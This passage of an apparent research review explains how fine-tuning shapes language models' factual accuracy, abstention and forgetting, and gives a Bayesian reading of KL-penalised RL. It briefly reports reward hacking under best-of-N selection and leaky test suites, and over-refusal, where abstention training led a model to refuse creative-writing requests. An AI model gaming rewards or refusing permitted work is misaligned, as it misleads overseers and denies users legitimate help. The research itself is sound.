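If the model refused at these rates on all 12,293 questions, the share of correct answers among those it gives would rise from 29% to about 51%, but it would lose roughly 1,000 correct answers. Associated falsehoods, which are concentrated on well-known subjects, would make up about 43% of its remaining errors, up from 16%. "Ten percent" is probably an associated falsehood too, given how often the phrase occurs in text about the brain, so the model might well keep repeating the myth after refusal training.

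The examples that a model learns to answer also affect how often it declines. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, split the target responses in a set of conversations into separate claims. They tested whether the base version of Qwen3 4B could recall each claim by asking five questions about it and drawing two answers to each. Then they built three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 302 refusals and 1,777 answers, and varied only which factual claims stayed in the answers:

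| Claims the model could recall | Biographies declined, out of 500 | Supported claims in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The same number of refusals had almost no effect when the other examples trained the model to state things it couldn't recall. The researchers also did not control the number of claims per answer, which varied somewhat between the sets.

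The full method removes every claim the base model can't recall and replaces the answer with a refusal if too little remains. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same conversations, it raised the share of supported claims in biographies from 36.0% to 56.2%. Refusals rose from 4 to 252, and the number of supported claims fell by about half, from 5,061 to 2,561. Most of the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made false claims. But the model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where a lack of knowledge was hardly a reason to refuse.

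Training a model to refuse harmful requests before training it to refuse questions beyond its knowledge can reduce its correct answers. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), this order reduced them substantially, while the reverse order preserved them. A high refusal rate may also overstate how often a model abstains. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and a related method raised refusals to 84–95% in one test of models that read images, but some responses mixed a refusal with other content. Reinforcement learning can instead reward abstention directly.

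### When specialist training reduces honesty

Fine-tuning for another purpose can make a model worse at abstaining. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites a benchmark of about 35,000 unanswerable questions on which fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention 24% worse.

*Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem in specialist training. The researchers define honesty as recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing them. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and separately on medical exam questions. The targets in such datasets are answers, so each training step can be expected to make "I don't know" slightly less likely, as it did in the brain example.

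After the HotpotQA training, the model was much less likely to decline questions with false premises. A probe could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the trained model's activations, even when the probe had been fitted on the original model. Just 60 training steps on "I don't know" examples restored much of the lost behavior. Shi and colleagues concluded that the model still encoded which questions it couldn't answer and had lost only the ability to express this.

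Their repair returns some of the weights to their values before the specialist training. It scores each neuron by the average squared gradient of the loss, once on 128 honesty examples and once on 128 examples of the specialist task. It then ranks the neurons by

$$r = s^{\text{hon}} \log \frac{s^{\text{hon}}}{s^{\text{task}}}$$

where $s^{\text{hon}}$ and $s^{\text{task}}$ are the two scores. A neuron ranks high if it matters a great deal for honesty and little for the task. The method selects the top half of the neurons in each layer, then keeps only those in the 40% of layers where fine-tuning moved them furthest. This amounts to a fifth of the parameters. After resetting these neurons, it adjusts them slightly, because their neighbors still have their fine-tuned values and the two groups no longer fit together.

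The main measure was the gap between a model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions, averaged over five benchmarks. For the HotpotQA model, the repair widened the gap from 31 to 43 percentage points, while accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 30.65% to 30.30%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 5,000 "I don't know" examples widened the gap only to 33 points and reduced accuracy to 27.05%. For the medical model, the repair widened the gap from 35 to 46 points without reducing accuracy.

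The gains were uneven. On the questions with false premises, the HotpotQA model's gap narrowed from 23 to 18 points. The choice of neurons also seems to matter less than the theory implies. Resetting random neurons and then making the adjustment gave a gap of 36 points, while resetting the selected neurons without the adjustment gave 33.

Three of the five benchmarks make questions unanswerable by inserting a false premise or something that doesn't exist. A model can often recognize such questions from their wording alone. A question about Kalai's birthday contains no such clue, so a probe that detects invented concepts might not detect that the model is about to guess a date.

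## How teaching new facts damages facts the model already knew

Training a Mistral model on the correct answers to TriviaQA questions made it much less accurate on that test, probably because some of the answers were new to it. Learning new facts can make a model forget facts it already knew.

### Sorting facts into known and unknown

To measure forgetting, researchers need to establish what a model knew beforehand. One question isn't enough, because the answer can change with the prompt. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, introduced a method named SLiCK, which asks the model the same question repeatedly, each time after a different handful of worked examples. It sorts facts into four categories:

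| Category | How the model answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer is right after every prompt | 46.6% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer is right after some prompts | 32.4% |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most probable answer is never right, but random draws sometimes are | 5.3% |
| Unknown | It never gives the right answer | 15.8% |

The shares come from *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026). They tested Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 3,530 questions, with 20 prompts per question. The questions covered which countries places are in, capitals, and the languages and origins of artworks.

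If the brain model gave the same probabilities after every prompt, the truth about the brain would be WeaklyKnown, since the myth would always be the most likely answer. Kalai's birthday would be Unknown to a model that never learned it. Unknown can also include facts that a model has stored but can't produce, like the true answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that models learn unknown facts more slowly than known ones, and that as they learn the unknown facts, they make more mistakes on the known ones. When they trained a model only on Unknown facts, its accuracy on HighlyKnown facts fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end of training. Stopping early avoided most of the damage but left most of the new facts unlearned.

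### Learning 8,000 new facts

Kaplan and colleagues separated the effect of new facts from the effect of fine-tuning itself. They trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones, and set aside other HighlyKnown facts for testing. A model can't easily infer one of these facts from another, so accuracy on the held-out facts mainly reflects what the model still retains.

In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its held-out accuracy peaked at 93%. As it then memorized the new facts, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points, to 78%. The fall stopped once the model had finished learning the new facts. When the researchers left out the Unknown facts, accuracy did not fall this way and ended at 95.8%.

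Accuracy fell more on held-out MaybeKnown facts, which the model knew less securely, dropping from about 64% to 43%. On WeaklyKnown facts, the model initially scored 15–17%. It still scored about 14% after training on the full mixture, but only 4–5% after training on HighlyKnown facts alone. The researchers suggest that training on well-known facts makes faint ones harder to retrieve. Leaving new facts out of the correction data therefore protects what a model knows well, but may suppress a true answer that it gives only occasionally, such as the brain model's.

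### Three explanations for the damage

Kaplan and colleagues considered three possible causes. Fine-tuning might teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, because every training example rewards answering. The model might have limited capacity, so that new facts displace old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that have similar internal representations. The first two explanations predict damage whatever the new subjects are called, while interference predicts damage mainly to facts about similar subjects.

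To test whether the names of new places affect how much a model forgets about real ones, researchers invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The questions and the kinds of answer were the same, and the model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell by 0–4 points, whether there were a thousand new places or a million.

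Two intermediate kinds of name, in which identifier pieces replaced one or two parts of a name-like string, gave intermediate results. This is what happened with 10,000 new facts of each kind:

| New names | Similarity to real cities before training | Fall in held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
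| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Similarity here is the average cosine between the model's activations for the new names and its activations for real cities, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

The experiment is strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of this damage. Recording which of about 200 countries is the right answer takes roughly 8 bits, so a million answers take about 8 million bits. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that language models can store 2–4 bits per parameter, which gives this model room for at least 3 billion bits. The experiment is weaker evidence against a habit of answering as the cause, because a model could learn to guess freely about strings that look like "Loc_fcfb46ee" without guessing more about cities.

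Measurements inside the model fit the interference explanation better. With both kinds of name, the representations of held-out places shifted by about 5% while the model learned the format. The shift then stayed at that level in the identifier runs but grew to about 11% in the name-like runs.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector *k*, its key, and each possible answer has a vector *u*. Learning that new subject *j* has answer *a* changes the logit of any answer *y* for an old subject *h* by approximately

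$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\bar u$ is the average of the answer vectors weighted by the model's current predictions, and the angle brackets denote a dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score for "Greece" as Milan's location also rises, because the two keys are similar. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy once "Greece" scores higher than "Italy".

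The disturbances from many new facts partly cancel, so their combined size typically grows with the square root of the number of facts. A hundred times as many facts at the same overlap should disturb an old one about ten times as much. A fact with a wide lead over its competitors can withstand more disturbance, which would explain why MaybeKnown facts were damaged more than HighlyKnown ones. The theory treats the keys as fixed, although measurements show that they move. Kaplan and colleagues use it only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

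### Hidden facts and lost facts

A model that has stopped giving an answer may still store it. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on two sets of invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly. The fine-tuning data never included the old biographies, so the facts that came back must have survived the collapse.

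Fine-tuning moved all the old representations in the same direction, towards the new answers. The new answers then ranked above the old ones, but most of the differences between old facts remained intact. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared movement, the collapse disappeared. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts. The slow decline came instead from an accumulation of small changes specific to each fact, and this loss lasted.

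When the new biographies overlapped with both old sets, recall of both declined. The experiments by Kaplan and colleagues resemble this case more closely, because the new and old facts had the same kinds of answer. In those experiments, held-out accuracy levelled off without recovering, and the representations of old places shifted together and also moved relative to each other. Some of the damage may still be lost access to facts the model has kept.

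### Learning new facts while keeping old ones

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation, in which a model learns from new data while staying close to the output distribution of an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it learned the format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then trained the model on known and new facts together with this loss, averaged over the examples:

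$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{z^{\text{teacher}}_j}{\tau}\right)\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\tfrac{z_j}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss. The KL divergence penalizes the model for departing from the teacher. It compares the teacher's logits $z^{\text{teacher}}_j$ with those of the model in training, $z_j$, at each of the *n* token positions. The weight $\lambda$, which the researchers set to 1, scales this penalty.

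The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the comparison emphasizes the most probable answers. Kaplan and colleagues used 0.5, which turns probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 into about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The factor $\tau^2$ offsets the temperature's effect on the size of the gradient.

The two parts of the loss conflict on a new fact because the teacher gives the new answer little probability. At a temperature of 1, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities are halfway between the teacher's and complete certainty about the target. If the target is the true answer to the brain question, the model gives 0.65 to the truth, 0.30 to the myth and 0.05 to "I don't know". If the teacher gave the correct answer almost no probability, that answer's probability would rise to about 0.5, and every other answer would keep half of its old probability. The new answer can therefore become the most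 likely while the others stay in the same order.

The table compares this method with alternatives on the same 16,000 facts. LoRA trains small added matrices instead of the full weights. The selective weight penalty discourages changes to weights that seem important for known facts.

| Training method | Held-out known facts | New facts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Penalty on moving any weight | 80.9% | 94.9% |
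| Selective weight penalty | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |
| Training attention layers only | 93.1% | 1.0% |

With self-distillation, the model lost about 2 points from the 93% peak and still learned almost as many new facts. Penalties on the weights worked less well, probably because they limit the size of a change regardless of which answers it affects. In the test with name-like places, applying the distillation penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens gave no protection. The penalty seems to help because it preserves how the model ranks plausible answers, such as one country against another.

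Training only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, protects old facts by preventing the model from learning new ones. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, a model trained this way learned the format but only 1% of the new facts. Training only the feed-forward layers, the other main layers, which process each token separately, gave almost the same result as training everything. Across all the combinations they tried, the more new facts a model learned under ordinary training, the more old ones it lost. In discussing models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, they also report that training all the attention weights did not prevent forgetting, and that they had to train only one of the attention matrices. A developer would need to check which attention weights can be trained without forgetting in their own model.

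Attention-only training suits a developer who wants to change only a model's format or manner.

Marek and colleagues obtained similar protection by having a model generate passages resembling its pretraining data, then applying a KL penalty to changes in its predictions on those passages during fine-tuning. When they taught a small Llama model to write code for designing computer chips, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on three tests of science and general knowledge. The method doesn't need the original training data, which developers of open models often don't publish.

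### Which facts and tasks suffer

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Dang, Hu and colleagues controlled what the model knew by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B about 2,000 of these people through biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions. In each run, the questions about one of the four kinds of fact were only about the 1,000 people the model hadn't been taught about.

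When the model was trained on unfamiliar facts of one kind, its accuracy on that kind fell by more than half, even for people it already knew. For example, accuracy on known birth years was 25.2% after training with unfamiliar birth years, compared with 54.9% when all the training facts were familiar. Accuracy on the other three kinds fell only slightly, partly because the training data still included known examples of them. On real questions drawn from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%.

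The damage was worse when all the training facts of one kind were new to the model than when the same number of new facts were mixed with known ones. Even a small group of entirely new facts of one kind did considerable damage. Developers correcting a narrow subject could create such a group accidentally, for example by adding only the birthdays a model gets wrong to its training data.

Training on reasoning problems about unfamiliar people reduced accuracy most on problems of the same type. Accuracy also fell more on direct questions than on other reasoning problems about the same kind of fact. Dang and colleagues attribute this to shared wording. In a further test, performance fell by 25.6% on the trained problem, by 16.6–18.8% on problems with similar wording, and by 5.9–6.7% on problems with different wording. Within each wording group, it made little difference whether a problem had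 the same meaning as the trained one.

They also found that learning unfamiliar facts made the model pay less attention to the person's name when answering and rely more on the rest of the question, which similar questions share. Shared wording can't be enough to cause the damage, though, because Kaplan and colleagues used the same question for real cities and random identifiers and saw little damage.

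The order of training matters too. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unfamiliar facts first and known facts last, with known facts making up 20% of the data. Its accuracy on known people came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Training on the same data in random order worked less well. Known facts of one kind also protected other kinds, so the training data did not need to repeat every kind of fact at risk.

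### Popular facts and collateral errors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, asked which of the facts a model answers correctly are most at risk. They built a network of 432,562 facts checked against Wikidata, linking facts that share a person, place or thing. They defined a fact's popularity as the number of facts in the network with the same answer. A fact whose answer is "United States" is very popular by this definition, even if few people have heard of its subject.

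In each test, researchers used LoRA to replace one true fact with a false one, for example by training a model to say that the capital of France is Lyon. The training data also included 500 ordinary question-and-answer pairs to limit wider damage. Across four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, 36% of the nearby facts they checked changed from right to wrong. Popular facts changed more often than unpopular ones in all four models. Replacing a popular fact also tended to cause more errors elsewhere, although only one model showed this clearly at every distance from the replaced fact.

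Similar names explain few of these errors. When the two names were almost identical, 63.5% of the neighboring facts became wrong, but less than 1% of all pairs had such similar names. The errors could still come from interference between representations, because names like Paris and Lyon can have similar representations even though they are spelled differently.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a popular fact shares its retrieval pathways with many others, so changing it disturbs them too. In the three models they examined, replacing a popular fact changed the attention to directly linked subjects more than replacing an unpopular one did. The pattern was inconsistent for more distantly linked subjects. Another possible explanation is that a model sometimes gets "United States" right by defaulting to a common answer, and a correct guess is easier to overturn than a well-stored fact.

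The researchers also tried to protect existing knowledge by penalizing changes to a model's answers on 100 popular facts unconnected to the update. In the 9-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of nearby facts that became wrong from 79.8% to 68.0%. Protecting 100 unpopular facts reduced it to 71.6%, and protecting random ones to 74.7%. Unpopular facts helped more than random ones, which suggests that popularity alone does not determine which facts are worth protecting.

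These tests replace truths with falsehoods, so they may overstate the damage from a real correction, which is more likely to agree with what the model already represents. The scoring also requires answers to match an accepted name, so a model that began to answer differently could score lower even if it still knew the facts. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier findings that forgetting after fine-tuning often reflects such a change in how a model responds. Damage from targeted weight edits is similarly hard to measure.

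### Larger models and ordinary training data

Size alone doesn't reliably prevent forgetting, although large deployed systems are much bigger than the models in these experiments. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, Kaplan and colleagues found that training that included new facts left held-out accuracy 11–12 points lower than training on known facts only. With self-distillation, the gap was 2–3 points. When Dang and colleagues repeated their main test on a model with 32 billion parameters, it lost 74% of its accuracy on the kind of fact that was unfamiliar in training, after only one pass through the data.

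Marek and colleagues found that larger models forget less than smaller ones that start at the same level of performance, because they have more spare capacity. They also showed that a model can run out of spare capacity. After they trained a network with only 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers often train small models for a long time because small models cost less to run, so limited capacity may matter for those models, though it doesn't explain the results with invented places.

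The training data in most of these experiments were also unusual. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' main dataset consisted of unknown facts, and training repeated them until the model had memorized nearly all of them. To test more typical conditions, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 instructions and responses from Alpaca, where facts appear only incidentally. Held-out accuracy fell by 7.4 points from its peak under ordinary fine-tuning and by 1.7 under self-distillation. After ordinary fine-tuning, however, accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than before training, a difference of about six of the 229 test questions.

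Short-answer questions let researchers count lost facts, but they don't show how often a chatbot would make the same mistakes in a long answer or when it can look something up. The largest current models store most of the facts on Wikipedia, so a correction that is wholly new to them is more likely to concern a recent event, a private record or an obscure person. A developer can supply such facts without changing the weights, by retrieving relevant documents and adding them to the prompt. *InstructReplay* cites a finding that this works better than fine-tuning a model on the documents' text.

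## A corrected output distribution as a Bayesian posterior

Self-distillation keeps a model close to its earlier output distribution while it learns new facts. Posterior adjustment also starts from the earlier distribution, but multiplies the probability of each answer by the evidence that it is true:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,L(y)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'} p(y')\,L(y')$$

Here $p(y)$ is the old probability of answer $y$, and $L(y)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence given that answer. Dividing by $Z$ makes the new probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, with the old distribution as the prior and the new one as the posterior.

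Suppose the evidence is a judge's approval. A good judge approves "virtually all of it" 90% of the time and "ten percent" 5% of the time. A mistaken judge, who believes the myth, does the reverse. Both approve "I don't know" half the time.

| Answer | Old probability | Good judge's likelihood | New probability | Mistaken judge's likelihood | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten percent | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
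| Virtually all of it | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| I don't know | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.08 |

The old distribution favors the myth over the truth by 2 to 1. The good judge's evidence favors the truth by 18 to 1, so the corrected distribution favors the truth by 9 to 1. If the evidence had favored the truth by less than 2 to 1, the myth would still be more probable.

### Why KL-penalised training has the same target

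The usual objective in reinforcement learning, average reward minus a KL penalty, can be written as

$$J(q) = \sum_y q(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

Here $q$ is the new distribution, $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the best $q$ puts all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, even if another answer's reward is only slightly lower.

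Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the penalty turns this into a Bayesian update. To see why, define a target distribution

$$p^*(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)} + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $p(y)$ and leaves

$$J(q) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

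The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the KL divergence is smallest when $q = p^*$, so the optimum is the old distribution times the exponentiated reward, normalised. This is posterior adjustment with $L(y) = e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

In the brain example, suppose $\beta$ is 1 and each reward is the logarithm of the good judge's likelihood. The old distribution then scores −1.90 on the objective and the posterior scores −1.05. A model that always gave the true answer would score −1.31, less than the posterior, because its larger KL penalty would outweigh its higher reward.

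If the reward is 1 for a true answer and 0 for anything else, training aims to multiply the odds of a true answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this to find the $\beta$ that gives a desired share $\mu$ of true answers when the old share is $A$:

$$\frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu} + \log\frac{1-A}{A}$$

Raising the brain model from 30% to 90% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.33.

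### In the weights or at generation

Training searches for weights whose output distribution is as close as possible to the target. As Korbak and colleagues point out, a program can instead leave the weights alone and sample from the target when someone asks a question. The simplest way is rejection sampling, in which the model drafts answers until the program accepts one, and each draft $y$ is accepted with probability $L(y)$. The good judge approves 35% of the brain model's drafts, so an accepted answer takes about three drafts on average.

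*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) also describes resampling from a batch. In 100 drafts, the brain model would typically write the myth 60 times, the truth 30 times and the abstention 10 times. Weighting each draft by its likelihood reduces these counts to 3, 27 and 5, so a weighted draw has a 27 in 35 chance of picking the truth, or about 77%. Smaller batches approximate the posterior less accurately.

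Always taking the highest-scoring draft is a different rule, and it can lead to reward hacking, which means selecting answers that score well without being good. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this happens when the reward model is imperfect and there are many drafts.

### When the judge is wrong

The formula is the same for the mistaken judge as for the good one, so it doesn't reveal the error. How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on whether they are random or systematic.

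In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled training with a reward of 1 or 0 and no KL penalty. As long as the judge's two error rates added up to less than 100%, false answers eventually disappeared, and the errors only slowed the process. Above that threshold, false answers took over. Rad and colleagues saw the same reversal when they used deliberately corrupted rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs.

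With a KL penalty, a noisy verifier can also weaken the final result, because it changes the target distribution. Suppose $\beta$ is set so that a perfect verifier takes the brain model to 90%. At the same $\beta$, the earlier example verifier, which accepts 70% of true answers and 20% of false ones, takes it only to 66%. Halving $\beta$ would make up for the halved training signal and restore the 90%.

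Experiments suggest that random errors in test results do little harm to training. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and inverted all the test results for randomly chosen groups of attempts. Training with correct results raised the score on new problems from 0.49 to 0.89. Inverting the results for 20% of the groups lowered the final score by less than 1 percentage point, and inverting 30% lowered it by 2 points, although the uncertainty was larger than these differences.

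Replacing the tests with a language model that predicted their results could do more damage. The best score was 0.90 with the real tests, 0.87 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.70 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Plesner and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but they drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas a model judge can repeat the same mistake.

Averages can hide such mistakes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied flaws that occur naturally in programming tests. Training did not increase the share of wrong programs that passed. But close to half of the reward earned through the flaws went to programs with real bugs, and these bugs were concentrated in particular tasks.

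### When the old model lacks the answer

An answer with zero prior probability has zero posterior probability, whatever the likelihood. Softmax never produces an exact zero, but a very small prior has nearly the same effect. Suppose a model that never learned Kalai's birthday spreads its guesses evenly over 365 dates. With a perfect verifier and the same $\beta$ of 0.33, the target probability of the right date is only 5.5%. Rejection sampling with that verifier would find the date after 365 drafts on average, but the information would come from the verifier.

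Training has the same limitation because it usually uses the model's own samples. If none of them contains a true answer, they all earn the same reward and training has nothing to reinforce. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, produced this failure with a small model on mathematics problems, where every attempt earned the same reward in 99.2% of the groups of attempts. Turning off the model's extended reasoning and doubling the length limit reduced this to 60%. The model may well have been able to solve many of these problems, since only 0.6% of the original attempts contained an answer the grading program could read.

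The KL penalty also hinders the correction when the prior is poor. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that the penalty preserves variety and helps generalization when the starting model is capable, but can hold back learning when that model is weak.

### When training misses the target

With a true-or-false reward, the target becomes the old distribution with the false answers removed as $\beta$ approaches zero. The true answers keep their relative probabilities, so a wording that was twice as likely as another remains so. Dymetman argues that training may not reach this distribution, because the network may be unable to represent it, and gradient steps may lead somewhere else even if it can.

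Dymetman demonstrated this with a toy model that generates three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match, but the model generates the last symbol based only on the middle one. Nine sequences are valid, and the target spreads its probability over all of them. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, the trained model generated 0, 0, 0 97% of the time. Even a model that could represent the target collapsed when $\beta$ was small, although starting from a solution for a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the problem.

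The collapse follows from the direction of the KL divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$ heavily penalizes a model for giving probability to answers that the target makes very unlikely, but only mildly for leaving out some of the target's good answers. Minimizing $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$ instead made the toy model cover all the valid sequences, but only 39% of its output was valid. A developer who wants true answers would be better off with a model that repeats one valid sequence.

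Collapse is more serious when the judge can be wrong. The mistaken judge's posterior still gives the truth a probability of 0.02, and applying the good judge's likelihoods to it would restore the original 2-to-1 ratio of myth to truth. If training had collapsed onto the myth, the truth would have almost no probability left for those likelihoods to raise.

### Applying whole-answer weights one token at a time

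A judge scores complete answers, but a model writes one token at a time. To sample from the posterior in this way, a program has to weight each token by how the answer is likely to end:

$$p^*(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\,V(y_{\le t}), \qquad V(y_{\le t}) = \sum_{\text{endings}} p(\text{ending} \mid y_{\le t})\,L(\text{whole answer})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text so far, $y_{\le t}$ is that text plus the new token, and $V$ is the average likelihood of the complete answers the old model would go on to write.

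Suppose the brain model's answers are "only ten percent", "virtually all of it" and "I don't know". The word "only" is neither true nor false, so a program that scores just the text so far leaves the word's probability at 0.60. If the model always continues with "ten percent", the program has no alternative to favor at the next step, and the myth's probability stays at 0.60. To reduce it to 0.09, a program must lower the probability of "only" because a false answer follows it.

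$V$ has to be an average of likelihoods. If a beginning is equally likely to lead to the myth or the truth, its $V$ under the good judge is 0.475. Averaging the logarithmic rewards and exponentiating the result gives 0.21, which is too low. Fan's step-by-step version of the theory has this problem if its step values are ordinary estimates of average reward.

Computing $V$ exactly would mean considering every possible ending, so programs estimate it. Zhao and colleagues train a function to predict $V$, generate several partial answers in parallel, copy the promising ones and drop the others. Tan, Ji and colleagues (*Beam Search as Test-Time Self-Distillation via Counterfactual Contexts*, 2026) generate 16 partial answers in chunks and keep the four with the highest scores after each chunk. They prove that token-by-token reweighting without lookahead is exact only at the last token. Chunks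 reduce the error but don't remove it, because the scores still ignore everything after the current chunk.

The reward compares the model's probabilities under a prompt for excellent reasoning and a prompt for wrong reasoning. Qwen2.5 7B solved 64.0% of 500 mathematics problems using a search with this reward, 57.0% using a similar search without it, and 32.6% using ordinary sampling. The reward and the search together improved accuracy, but these results don't measure how much of the improvement comes from looking further ahead.

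Lookahead isn't always worth the extra computation. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) compared token-level weights with a more compute-intensive whole-answer correction and found that the correction mostly changed the wording. In that method the model writes its answer after several complete lines of reasoning, which had probably already determined most of the content.

### When the result is really a posterior

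If the judge approves answers with the stated probabilities, the brain calculation is exact Bayesian inference. The posterior is the probability that the model wrote each answer, given that the judge approved it. Korbak and colleagues' derivation has the same form, with rewards that are zero or negative, $\beta$ equal to 1, and $e^{r(y)}$ as the probability that answer $y$ is acceptable.

Even then, we could read 0.77 as the probability that people use virtually all of their brains only if the prior measured how likely each answer was to be true. Pretraining instead fits the prior to what people write. "I don't know" isn't a claim about the brain, so its likelihood of 0.50 is a decision about how much to favor abstention.

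With most rewards, the word "posterior" is only an analogy, because a preference score isn't the probability of any event and the developer chooses $\beta$. Fan therefore calls $e^{r/\beta}$ a pseudo-likelihood and the resulting distribution a generalized, or Gibbs, posterior. Fan contrasts this with the true Bayesian posterior that an ideal model would compute from worked examples in a prompt. In that case, each possible task has a prior probability, and the examples have a definite probability under each task, so the likelihood is an actual probability.

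Fan claims that different kinds of fine-tuning are equivalent only in their objectives and the form of their updates. Fan also describes KL-penalised training as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,q)$, which is correct for supervised fine-tuning on reward-weighted answers. For KL-penalised training, the derivation above gives the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, and *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) does too. The two directions have the same solution if the network can represent the target, but their solutions can differ greatly if it can't. In Fan's experiment, two reinforcement learning algorithms produced updates with a cosine similarity of 1.00 under favorable conditions, while the similarity between one of them and reward-weighted fine-tuning was only 0.1–0.2.

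Treating a pseudo-likelihood as real evidence can make a model overconfident. Halving $\beta$ squares every likelihood, as if a second, independent judge had reached the same verdict. In the brain example, this raises the probability of the true answer from 0.77 to 0.90 with no new evidence. Training a model on a judge's rewards and then using the same judge to reweight its answers has the same effect. With the mistaken judge, it raises the probability of the myth from 0.89 to 0.95.

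## Training with preferences and rewards for true answers

KL-penalised training usually needs a reward model to score answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains without one, directly on ranked pairs of answers. For a question about how much of the brain people use, a pair might rank "virtually all of it" above "ten percent".

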